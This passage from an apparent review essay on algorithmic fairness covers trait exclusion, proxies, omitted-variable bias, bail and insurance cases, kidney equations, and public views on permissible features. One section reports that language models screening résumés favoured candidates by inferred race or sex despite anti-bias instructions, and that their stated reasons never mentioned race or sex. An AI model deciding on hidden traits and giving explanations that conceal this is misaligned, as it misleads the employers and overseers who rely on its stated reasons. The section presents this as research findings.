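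Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent out job applications in a large field experiment and found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. A common interpretation is that employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a record used race to guess.

These results are a strong argument against hiding useful facts in the hope of helping a group, but they don't show that a longer list of features always helps. In the table, reading essays raises the number of graduates to 450 and lowers the number of disadvantaged students to 71. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that this can happen. Their improved rule admits more disadvantaged students partly because it uses group membership in their favour, which a ban on the trait would prevent. The trouble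 in their model starts when the college leaves out the essay, and leaving out group membership does no harm as long as the college knows everything else that matters.

The assumption that merit depends only on recorded features often fails in practice. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, two arrests are weaker evidence of crime for that group than for others. A model can correct for this if it is given the defendant's group, but otherwise it will overstate the group's risk.

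### Richer information in a simulation

Di Bello and Gong (2023), in *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, compare a doctor who diagnoses from a few symptoms with one who considers all of them. They call the second more conscientious, and use artificial data to test whether considering more information also makes an algorithm fairer.

Each simulated person has 20 numerical attributes, which together determine whether the person has the outcome, such as a default. Eight of the attributes are distributed differently in the two groups, so one group has the outcome more often, although group membership is not a cause. Di Bello and Gong fitted a series of models to 100,000 of these people, from one that used no attributes to one that used all 20, and tested the models on other simulated people.

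The average squared error fell as the models used more attributes, and the model with all 20 made no errors. The models also came closer to what Di Bello and Gong call predictive parity, where the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to have the outcome. The two groups had equal rates of false alarms and of missed cases only when the model used none of the attributes or all of them. In between, adding an attribute could widen or narrow the gap.

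In one variation, Di Bello and Gong left out all eight attributes linked to the group. The group with more defaulters then had fewer false alarms than the other group, but more missed cases. With a mixture of attributes, the pattern reversed. Excluding the linked attributes therefore protects innocent members of the higher-risk group if a flag leads to jail, but leaves more of that group's sick members without treatment if a flag leads to medical care.

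Di Bello and Gong acknowledge that their result holds only if every added attribute is a real predictor and the model is well specified. They also note that long lists of attributes leave too few comparable people, and that collecting more facts costs money and intrudes on people's privacy. When they reran the simulation with outcomes that depended partly on chance, even the model with all 20 attributes made mistakes and treated the groups unequally.

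Their simulation also never gives a model group membership as a feature, so it can't show whether adding race or sex to a list of features helps. They do warn against using group membership alone, because a model that gives everyone their group's average is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between members of the same group.

### Sex in recidivism scores

Courts have had to decide whether a tool may use a sensitive trait directly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the appeal of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the score violated his right to due process, both because the company kept its method secret and because the tool took his sex into account.

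The court ruled unanimously against Loomis. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), and the court reasoned that considering sex therefore makes the tool more accurate. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

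The court's point about accuracy has good support. In 2018 Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reported that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven out of ten reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Whatever use COMPAS made of sex did not remove the difference, so a judge who took the scores at face value would have overestimated women's risk by about two points.

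Whether this harms a particular woman depends on the cutoff. Consider a group of defendants who look the same on every permitted feature. If a share $m$ of them are women, who reoffend at rate $a$, and the rest are men, who reoffend at rate $b$, a calibrated model that can't see sex gives them all the score

$$s = ma + (1-m)b.$$

Suppose the group has 200 women with a rate of 48% and 800 men with a rate of 60%. A score that ignores sex is 57.6% for everyone, close to the men's rate because most defendants are men. A court that detains everyone whose score is above a cutoff would decide as follows.

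| Cutoff | Detained if the model uses sex | Detained if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | everyone | everyone |
| 55% | the 800 men | everyone |
| 59% | the 800 men | nobody |
| 65% | nobody | nobody |

At a cutoff of 55%, leaving out sex puts 200 women in jail, of whom 104 would not have reoffended. At 59%, it frees 800 men, of whom 480 will reoffend and 320 will not. At the other two cutoffs it changes nothing. Whether a ban on using sex protects women or men therefore depends on the cutoff.

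Loomis could still complain that he can't help being a man, and the court's answer about accuracy doesn't address that. On Jorgensen's view, it is impermissible to increase anyone's punishment because of their sex. A court could meet both concerns by assigning women a 48% risk and leaving men at 57.6%. It would then predict about 557 reoffenders in a group that has 576. Statistics can't settle whether it is fair to knowingly underestimate the risk from men to avoid holding their sex against them.

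### Sex in European insurance

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices. A 2004 directive required equal treatment but let member states make an exception where sex was a major factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in March 2011. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to offer new customers prices that don't depend on their sex.

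Insurance, unlike bail, has no cutoff. Every change in estimated risk changes the price, so leaving out sex moves money between men and women whenever their risks differ. Which sex gains depends on the product. Young men's car accidents cost insurers more than young women's. If claims average £1,500 a year for young men and £900 for young women, and equal numbers of each buy insurance, a single price of £1,200 costs every young woman £300 extra.

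The same rule benefits women when they retire. An annuity pays a fixed income for life in return for a lump sum, and women live longer on average. Suppose men draw the income for 20 years and women for 23, and ignore interest and the insurer's costs. For £100,000, an insurer that priced by sex could pay a man £5,000 a year and a woman £4,348. If equal numbers of men and women bought annuities at a single rate, it could pay everyone £4,651 a year. A woman would gain £303 a year and a man would lose £349.

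These figures hold only if nobody changes their behaviour. If half the men decide that £4,651 is a bad deal and keep their savings, the pool contains twice as many women as men, and the insurer can pay only £4,545. The women's gain falls from £303 to £197. Drivers can't leave as easily because the law makes them insure their cars, although some young women may put off driving.

The gap between men's and women's car premiums grew, which surprised many people. The British comparison site Confused.com reported that men paid about £27 a year more than women in 2012, before the rule took effect, and about £101 more four years later. It is not clear that young women lost what the simple calculation predicts. These figures are averages over the policies people bought, so they also reflect differences in cars, mileage and claims, and can't isolate the effect of the ruling. But they show that a ban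 on asking about sex doesn't necessarily bring men's and women's prices together. Insurers still knew what people drove and what they did for a living, which can act as proxies for sex.

### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests the kidneys are failing. An equation estimates the kidneys' filtration rate from the creatinine level, age and sex. A widely used American equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured filtration rates, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

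The factor made Black patients look healthier. This mattered for transplants because, in the United States, a patient not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney only when the estimate falls to 20 or below. In 2021 the equation's developers published a new version, fitted without race. The two equations give these results for a 50-year-old man.

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
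|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 3.6 | 21.5, does not qualify | 19.7, qualifies |
| Other man | 3.6 | 18.6, qualifies | 19.7, qualifies |
| Other man | 3.5 | 19.2, qualifies | 20.4, does not qualify |

The old equation gave a Black man a higher estimate of kidney function than a non-Black man with the same blood test, so the Black man had to become sicker before his waiting time could begin. The new equation treats them alike, but it raises the estimates of everyone who isn't Black. According to a national projection published in 2023, about 434,000 Black adults would newly count as having chronic kidney disease, and about 5.5 million other adults would no longer count as having it.

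Removing race does not necessarily remove an error. The researchers checked both equations against direct measurements of kidney function, which require injecting a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. The median errors, in the same units, were as follows.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
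| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients, and the 2021 equation underestimates it by about as much. The 2021 equation is also less accurate for other patients, and the gap between the two groups' errors is wider. Including race therefore made the old equation somewhat more accurate. Removing it still helped Black patients who needed a transplant, because patients with lower estimates get onto the waiting list sooner.

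An underestimate of kidney function can also harm a patient. A doctor who believes that a patient's kidneys are weak may lower the dose of a cancer drug or withhold it, and a hospital may turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney to a relative. Patients can't choose a different equation for each clinic, so an estimate that helps them in one can hurt them in another.

Besides changing the equation for new patients, the transplant network required hospitals from January 2023 to identify Black candidates whose waiting time would have started earlier without the race factor and to correct their records. By mid-March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 candidates had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time. This was a large change for people who often wait several years for a kidney. The number of kidneys didn't change, so other candidates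 moved back in the queue. Hospitals had to use race to decide whose records to correct, which a strict rule against considering race would have forbidden.

A better measurement can avoid much of this conflict. Like creatinine, the blood protein cystatin C shows how well the kidneys filter, but it depends less on muscle. The researchers found that an equation that used both substances and left out race was more accurate than one with creatinine alone and treated the two groups more equally. A doctor who knows a patient's cystatin C level has much less reason to look at race, just as someone at the Cosmos Club did when they could see a uniform.

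### What accuracy cannot decide

Nobody has found an equivalent of cystatin C for most social predictions. Sex predicts reoffending for reasons researchers only partly understand, so a court can't replace it with whatever it stands in for. Until someone finds a better feature, the effect of excluding a trait has to be worked out case by case. Baumann identified cases in which constraints meant to make decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off.

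As in the bail example, leaving out a trait moves a group's score toward the average of everyone who shares its other features. If a high score brings a burden, this helps groups whose rate is above that average and harms groups whose rate is below it. If a high score brings a benefit, such as a visit from a nurse, the effect is reversed. When a decision depends on a cutoff, the change affects people only if the cutoff lies between their scores with and without the trait. This reasoning assumes that the records measure the outcome equally well in every group. If they don't, a group's recorded rate can be above average while its true rate is below, and a model may need the trait to detect the difference.

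A legislature can use such calculations to work out whom an exclusion would help and by how much, but people who agree on every number can still disagree about what to do. Many who object to raising a black defendant's score because of his race would accept the rule in the college example that admits talented disadvantaged applicants first. They distinguish between using a trait to relieve a disadvantaged group's burdens and using it to add to them. Gains to some members of a group also don't obviously make up for losses to others, since the young employee who benefits from a ban on using age can't share that benefit with Ana.

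The hardest cases are those in which the trait predicts the outcome, no better feature is available, and using the trait burdens the people it describes. Suppose that black defendants with a certain record miss 33% of their hearings, that the rate for all defendants with that record is 30%, and that a court detains anyone above 32%. The court will detain 100 black defendants with this record if the tool uses race, and release them if it doesn't. If they are released, about 33 will miss a hearing and 67 will attend. Bolinger's argument gives a reason to accept the missed hearings, since this kind of inference already burdens black defendants in many other settings. A prosecutor who thinks 33 missed hearings are too many has to justify counting race against the 67 who would have attended.

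## Whether an exclusion holds when the model can infer the trait

A court that decides race may not count against defendants will probably tell the tool's developer to delete race from the records. This may not be enough, because the tool can still use proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about an excluded one. Xiang gives a well-known example in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. Amazon built a tool to sort job applications and trained it on past applicants' résumés and hiring outcomes. Women had been hired less often than men, and the tool learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and members of a "women's chess club" before Amazon abandoned it.

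### How the trait returns

Proxies are rarely as obvious as a women's college. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, show how an ordinary feature takes over part of an excluded trait's role. They invent 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white, and predict who will miss a hearing. Let $x$ be 1 for a defendant with a criminal record and $z$ be 1 for a Black defendant. A linear rule fitted to both features gives the score

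$$\hat{y} = 0.038 + 0.541x + 0.330z.$$

A record adds 54.1 percentage points to a defendant's score, and being Black adds 33.0.

Now the developer deletes race. In this example, 40 of the 50 Black defendants have a record, but only 15 of the 50 white defendants do. Black defendants therefore make up 72.7% of the people with a record and 22.2% of those without one, a difference of 50.5 points. If $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are the original weights on the record and on race, and $\alpha$ is this difference, the new weight on the record is

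$$\beta_x + \beta_z\alpha = 0.541 + 0.330 \times 0.505 \approx 0.71.$$

Statisticians call the change omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the trait has no effect of its own or no link to the feature. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example in which the trait doesn't help predict claims once the insurer's other features are known, so dropping it changes no prices.

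The word "bias" is slightly misleading here, because the new rule is calibrated. It gives everyone with a record a score of 81.8%, and 45 of those 55 people do miss a hearing. But a white defendant with a record would have scored 57.9% if the tool had used race. His score is higher without race because it is based on a group in which 40 of 55 people are Black.

When the tool uses race, Black defendants score 60 points higher than white ones on average. Race itself accounts for 33 of these points, and the other 27 arise because more Black defendants have records. Deleting race reduces the gap to 35 points, so about 8 of race's 33 points remain. In a linear model, the share of a trait's effect that remains equals the share of its variation that the permitted features explain, which is about a quarter here. If the permitted features predicted race perfectly, deleting it would change nobody's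 score, and every defendant would still have the same reference class even though the court had formally excluded race.

A developer can get near that point without a close proxy. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group have some feature. Guessing a person's group from this feature alone is right 60% of the time. With 21 such features, guessing the group that most of them indicate is right about 83% of the time, and with 101 features about 98%. These figures assume that the features are independent within each group. Real features overlap, so the accuracy would rise more slowly, but it still follows, as Xiang concludes, that removing the closest proxies does little if enough weak ones remain.

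### Removing proxies one by one

Developers of criminal justice tools have often tried to remove proxies anyway. The US Parole Commission dropped employment, education and several other features from its risk score because they were "heavily correlated with race". Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight common tools and found that all of them left out race and used some measure of past crime, but they differed on education and employment, with no clear principle behind the choices. When Yang and Dobbie examined data on 264,379 men released before trial in New York City, every feature they tested was correlated with race, so removing all the correlated features would have left nothing to predict with.

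Lenders face the same problem, and some keep lists of features marked green, yellow or red. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a more consistent test. Sharma, who works at the American lender Upstart, asks how much any range of a feature's values raises the odds that a person belongs to a group. If the group is a share $\pi$ of the population and the lender won't allow a feature to multiply the odds by $B$ or more, it flags the feature when the group's share among people with some range of values reaches

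$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

Sharma would then adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a credit history reveals age, because a 25-year-old can't have had credit for 30 years. A lender that recorded every history longer than ten years as "ten" would hide the difference between applicants of 40 and 70 but keep some useful information. Sharma's general method learns such corrections from the data. On synthetic and public datasets, adjusting the features gave better predictions than removing them.

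This test improves on sorting features by intuition, but it is applied to one feature at a time. Each of the 101 features above multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.5, so all of them would pass, even though together they nearly always reveal the group.

### Averaging the trait out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a different remedy, which Yang and Dobbie apply to bail. The developer includes the trait when fitting the model, so that the weights on the other features don't also reflect the trait. When scoring a new person, the model uses the population average of the trait instead of that person's value. In the invented example, the developer enters every defendant as "50% Black".

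| Defendant | Race used | Race deleted | Race averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with a record | 90.9% | 81.8% | 74.4% |
| White, with a record | 57.9% | 81.8% | 74.4% |
| Black, no record | 36.8% | 11.1% | 20.3% |
| White, no record | 3.8% | 11.1% | 20.3% |
| Gap between group averages | 60 points | 35 points | 27 points |

Averaging removes the 8 points that deletion left, but the scores are no longer calibrated. People with a record score 74.4% and miss hearings 81.8% of the time, while people without one score 20.3% and miss them 11.1% of the time. A court that detained everyone who scored above 15% would release all 45 people without a record, ten of whom are Black, if the developer had deleted race, but would detain them all if the developer had averaged it out.

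Insurers use a version that doesn't require a linear model. If $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected claim or default rate for someone with features $x$ and trait $d$, then, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains, the two methods differ only in how they weight the possible traits:

$$\text{deleted: } \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x) \qquad \text{averaged: } \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d).$$

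Deletion weights each value of the trait by how common it is among people with the same remaining features, so it amounts to guessing the trait. Averaging instead uses the same weights for everyone.

The difference is small for Ana's lender, which refuses her either way. A quarter of its self-employed borrowers are under 30, compared with 30% of all borrowers. Deleting age therefore gives Ana 18%, and averaging it out gives her 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17.6%. Averaging would also make the lender forecast about 982 defaults instead of the actual 1,000, although other choices of weights can correct the total.

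The New York data likewise contain little leakage. Yang and Dobbie simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores.

| Treatment of race | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that over five years, averaging instead of deleting would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants citywide and led to 76 more missed court dates. Because the number of releases is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released. That matters to the people concerned, but most of the change came from deleting race. Yang and Dobbie's phrase "the folly of relying on commonly used algorithms" is stronger than these figures support. But their model had only eleven features besides race, and thousands of features could carry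 much more information about race.

### Independence and the need for data

Averaging leaves a gap of 27 points in the invented example because more Black defendants have records. If biased policing explains some of those records, part of this gap is an effect of race. Yang and Dobbie suggest fitting the model to white defendants only and applying it to everyone, because they assume white defendants' records are a better guide to what they did. This changes how much weight the model gives a record, but more Black defendants would still have one.

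A court could go further and require the score to be independent of race, meaning that each score is equally common among Black and white defendants, so nobody could learn anything about a defendant's race from it. When a criminal record is the only permitted feature, the tool can meet this requirement only by giving all 100 defendants the same score, which makes it useless. With more features, it could still give some defendants different scores. It could also use each defendant's race to cancel the gap, but it would then treat people with identical records differently.

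*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) defends treating evidence differently by race when race influences that evidence. If being Black makes a person more likely to face incriminating eyewitness testimony, the same testimony should count for less against a Black defendant. This addresses biased records directly, but it requires an estimate of how much race influences the evidence.

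Most of these remedies require the developer to collect the trait that the model may not use.

| Remedy | Trait of past cases | Trait of the new person |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the trait | not needed | not needed |
| Delete or adjust proxies | needed to find them | not needed |
| Average the trait out | needed | not needed |
| Make the score independent of the trait | needed | needed for some methods |
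| Adjust evidence for the trait's influence | needed | needed |

Xiang reports that developers rarely have such data unless a law makes them collect it, partly because they fear that holding it would expose them to lawsuits. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Errors in these estimates make proxies look weaker than they are, so Sharma lowers the threshold.

With data on the trait, a developer can also compare whole models. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that a decision-maker use the model with the weakest total proxy power. Model multiplicity, the existence of many models with similar accuracy, makes this practical, but even the best available model could still leak a great deal of information about the trait.

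### Models that read the whole file

A language model that screens job applications reads each résumé as text, without a feature list, and nobody has decided in advance whether a hobby or a college may count. An employer can tell the model to ignore race and sex but can't easily check that it does.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on models released in 2024 and 2025. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompts gave little other context, four models with downloadable weights each chose to interview Black and white candidates at rates less than two percentage points apart.

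The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. One model, Mistral Small, selected Black candidates for interview at a rate 11 percentage points higher than white candidates with the same résumé. Three leading commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models for reasons first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

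The models' stated reasons did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

Removing names didn't solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Prestige or location could explain part of this, although they chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities.

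They then tried to remove race and sex inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $u$ that represents race. At each layer, they replaced every activation $v$ with

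$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. After this change, all candidates have the same position on the race direction, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. They did the same for sex.

The gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions with a separate set of invented cases, the change also reduced the gaps between colleges. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to prestige. The method may not work everywhere. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on two smaller models, cut bias by about half and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

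### What permission can mean without a list

When a model has no feature list, a rule against an employer using race could apply to the text the model reads, to what it represents internally, or to how its decisions change when race changes.

Limiting the text the model sees is the closest equivalent of a feature list and the easiest rule to check, but also the easiest to defeat. If names are deleted, the model may still infer the trait from the colleges, and deleting those too removes information that an employer may legitimately want. A full résumé or case file contains many weak proxies, and no editor could remove them all without removing most of the file.

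A rule about internal representations targets the inference, and in the résumé experiment it worked much better than instructions. But only someone with access to the model's activations can apply or verify it, which excludes most employers that rent a commercial model. A small gap between racial groups in the tested situations doesn't prove that no trace of race remains in the model. Removing the model's ability to represent race also prevents it from using race to correct for biased records.

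Anyone who can send a model two résumés that differ only in the name can test its decisions. Models that passed with a bare prompt failed once the prompt described a company, so the results depend heavily on the setting. The test can also miss omitted-variable bias. In the bail example, a tool without race gives two defendants with records the same 81.8%, whatever their race, so it passes even though the record's weight is inflated. To detect this, the tester would have to ask how the record might have differed if the defendant had been of another race, which requires a theory of what race affects.

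Testing decisions in realistic settings still seems the best minimum requirement for language models, since it doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation. But a law requiring such tests must specify what the tester holds fixed, because if only the name changes, the law permits every other proxy.

### When using a proxy counts as using the trait

What to hold fixed depends on which proxies an exclusion should cover, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about which ones it should. One view is that a proxy counts as the trait if someone chose it because it tracks the trait. In redlining, for example, American banks in the 1960s circled minority and low-income neighbourhoods on maps in red ink and refused to lend there. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, note that before algorithms, law and ethics concentrated on such intentions. But a model can find a correlation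 that nobody was looking for, and on this view a developer could escape blame by never asking why a feature works.

Another view focuses on why the feature predicts the outcome. Kassam and Marino discuss an example by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, in which a health insurer's algorithm finds that people who visit a free website about a genetic mutation later make larger claims. The visits predict claims because people with the mutation are more likely to visit, not because visiting makes anyone ill. Charging visitors more is therefore a way of charging for the mutation, even if nobody at the insurer intended it. Under a US Federal Reserve definition that Sharma cites, a feature is likewise a proxy only if it predicts solely through its link to the group.

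A criminal record isn't a proxy by this strict definition, because it also predicts missed hearings among defendants of the same race. Treating proxy use as a matter of degree makes more sense. In the invented example, 16.6 of the record's 70.7 points come from race, and averaging removes those 16.6 points.

However, "come from race" describes a regression result rather than a cause, and Yang and Dobbie say their method doesn't need causal estimates. Race's 33 points presumably stand for facts missing from the data, such as distance from the court or inflexible working hours. If the developer added those facts, race's own weight would shrink, and so would the part of the record's weight that counts as a proxy for race. Whether a feature is a proxy would then depend partly on which other features the developer had included.

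Kassam and Marino argue for judging a proxy by whether using it in a particular setting worsens or reduces existing racial inequality. They take an example from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which a car insurer tracks where people drive. A driver with a low-paid job and irregular hours regularly passes through neighbourhoods with high accident risks and pays more as a result. The route may be equally risky for drivers of every race, so the insurer isn't using it to detect race. But what matters to Kassam and Marino is that Black Americans are poorer on average and would bear more of the cost.

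Their account includes harms that the other views don't cover, but it makes an exclusion much harder to apply. Most useful features affect racial groups unequally, so a court or regulator would have to judge the social effects of each use instead of checking a list. The same feature could be acceptable in one tool and not in another.

These views lead to very different conclusions about the résumé experiment. As far as anyone knows, no developer intended the models to favour Black candidates, so under a test of intention there was probably no discrimination. Under a test of why the college mattered, the models did use race, because the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralized the race direction. On Kassam and Marino's account, the extra interviews for Black candidates might be acceptable because they might reduce racial inequality. A white candidate who lost an interview because of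 the inference could reply that the employer had promised not to consider race at all.

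## Who should decide which features are permitted

The white candidate can hold the employer to its promise not to consider race, but he had no part in deciding what it promised. People scored by a model rarely have any say in what it may use. A lender, software vendor or regulator usually decides which features are permitted before anyone applies.

The argument for changing this is that if no reference class is the correct one, the lender's records can't show whether to use 18% or 12% when deciding on Ana's loan. People who accept both figures can still disagree about which list of features is fair. Skill at fitting models doesn't give statisticians special insight into that disagreement, so it doesn't entitle them to settle it for everyone else.

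Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about AI design in general. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, but the choice between them still matters a great deal. When such options affect people differently, the choice is political. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people affected a way to object, and to treat their objections as reasons to revise the design.

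This argument shows that statisticians have no special claim to decide, but it doesn't show who has a better one. A lender can claim the right to decide because it is risking its own money. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the law often requires governments to have good reasons for their rules, partly because citizens can't take their case to a different government, while firms are often free to decide for poor reasons. They add that people still expect lenders and employers to justify decisions with serious consequences. The lender's claim is therefore stronger when applicants can easily borrow elsewhere, and a court deciding on bail can't make it.

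Lay people can also choose badly. Voters might ban age to protect the young without realizing that Ana would then be denied her loan. A majority that distrusts a religious minority might vote to let insurers ask about religion. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues want developers to consult the public about features, but they accept that people tend to be bad at predicting how a feature will affect decisions.

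### What people think of bail features

How much it matters who decides depends partly on whether people agree. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that the risk tool COMPAS collects from defendants. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use each kind in bail decisions. The table gives the answers of the 196 who came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Some gave a neutral rating, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

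| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
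| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, recruited by a survey firm to resemble the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed with one another less.

More than half of the first group objected to five of the ten features, although none of the ten is race or sex. To find out why, the researchers listed eight properties that might matter. Four concern the feature itself: whether officials can assess it reliably, whether it is relevant, whether it is private, and whether the person can choose to change it. The other four concern causes and effects: whether the feature makes people break their bail conditions, whether using it could trap them in a vicious cycle, whether using it harms legally protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group causes the feature. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers. They gave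 a reason outside the eight in fewer than 3%, though this may be because they were choosing from a list.

In the main survey, people disagreed most about causes and effects. Yet a single formula predicted from a respondent's ratings of the eight properties whether they would call a feature fair. It was right 88% of the time in the first group, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, which research might settle.

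This is encouraging, but the inference is less certain than the prediction. Someone may call a feature irrelevant because they dislike it. Some of the "facts" also involve moral judgments. For example, whether a defendant can choose to change his neighbourhood depends on how much hardship moving would have to cause before we say he has no choice.

### Politics and experience

In December 2021, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked another 329 Americans about eight features from the Broward County data in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. Conservatives found most features fairer than liberals did. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-level scale from very liberal to very conservative, a difference of nearly a point between the two extremes. But groups with different politics ranked the features in almost the same order. They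 rated the current charge and past offences as fairest, juvenile records lower, and age, sex and race lowest.

A vote would be much easier if everyone ranked the features in the same order. The only lists worth considering would then be the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on. Voters would disagree only about where to stop, and the median voter's stopping point would normally beat any other in a head-to-head vote. However, the survey compared the average rankings of political groups, and individuals within a group may differ more.

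Only about 48 respondents (15%) had attended a bail hearing, and they rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did. The survey can't show that the hearings changed their minds, but the difference supports the researchers' suggestion that people with direct experience should sit on the bodies that oversee such tools.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of whether people find algorithms fair. Of these, 23 took place in the United States, and only one each in South Korea and China. Criminal justice was the most common subject. A regulator in another country would learn little about its own public from these studies.

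### From approval to a list

A developer who wants to follow public opinion has to turn ratings of single features into a list. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed measuring the fairness of a list $F$ by the share of people who approve of every feature on it:

$$\text{fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|},$$

where $U$ is everyone asked and $U_f$ is those who think feature $f$ is fair to use. An algorithm then searches for the most accurate list that enough people accept.

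Because people are poor at judging a feature's consequences, the researchers asked raters whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it led to more false alarms for one group than for another. The developer works out from the data which effects a feature has and counts the answers to the questions that match those effects. For each of two datasets, one from Broward County and one from police stops in New York, 200 people rated every feature. Lists of features that more people accepted also tended to spread errors more evenly between groups, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

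The measure is demanding because adding a feature can lower it but never raise it. Majorities accept each of the first four features in the table of bail features, but the separate percentages establish only that between 19% and 62% of people accept all four. In an extreme case, two-thirds of voters could approve each of three features while every voter rejects one of them. A separate vote on each feature would then admit all three, producing a list that nobody accepts.

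Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, let a developer choose how much weight to give unfairness relative to accuracy. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose the weight.

Experts and algorithms can also choose features together. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) tested how 216 people in Britain responded to this option. Each participant judged medical cases and football matches, saw a model's advice, and could then change their answer, earning a bonus for correct answers. About half the participants chose whether experts, an algorithm or both would select the model's features, while the experimenters assigned the others a method at random.

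People most often chose the combination, then experts, then the algorithm alone. But neither the method nor being allowed to choose it made a significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Kornowicz and Thommes point out this gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. A vendor therefore has little reason to expect that involving experts will make users trust a model more. However, the participants were using the model rather than being scored by it, as loan applicants might be, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to who selects the features in a model that scores them.

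### Agencies and their vendors

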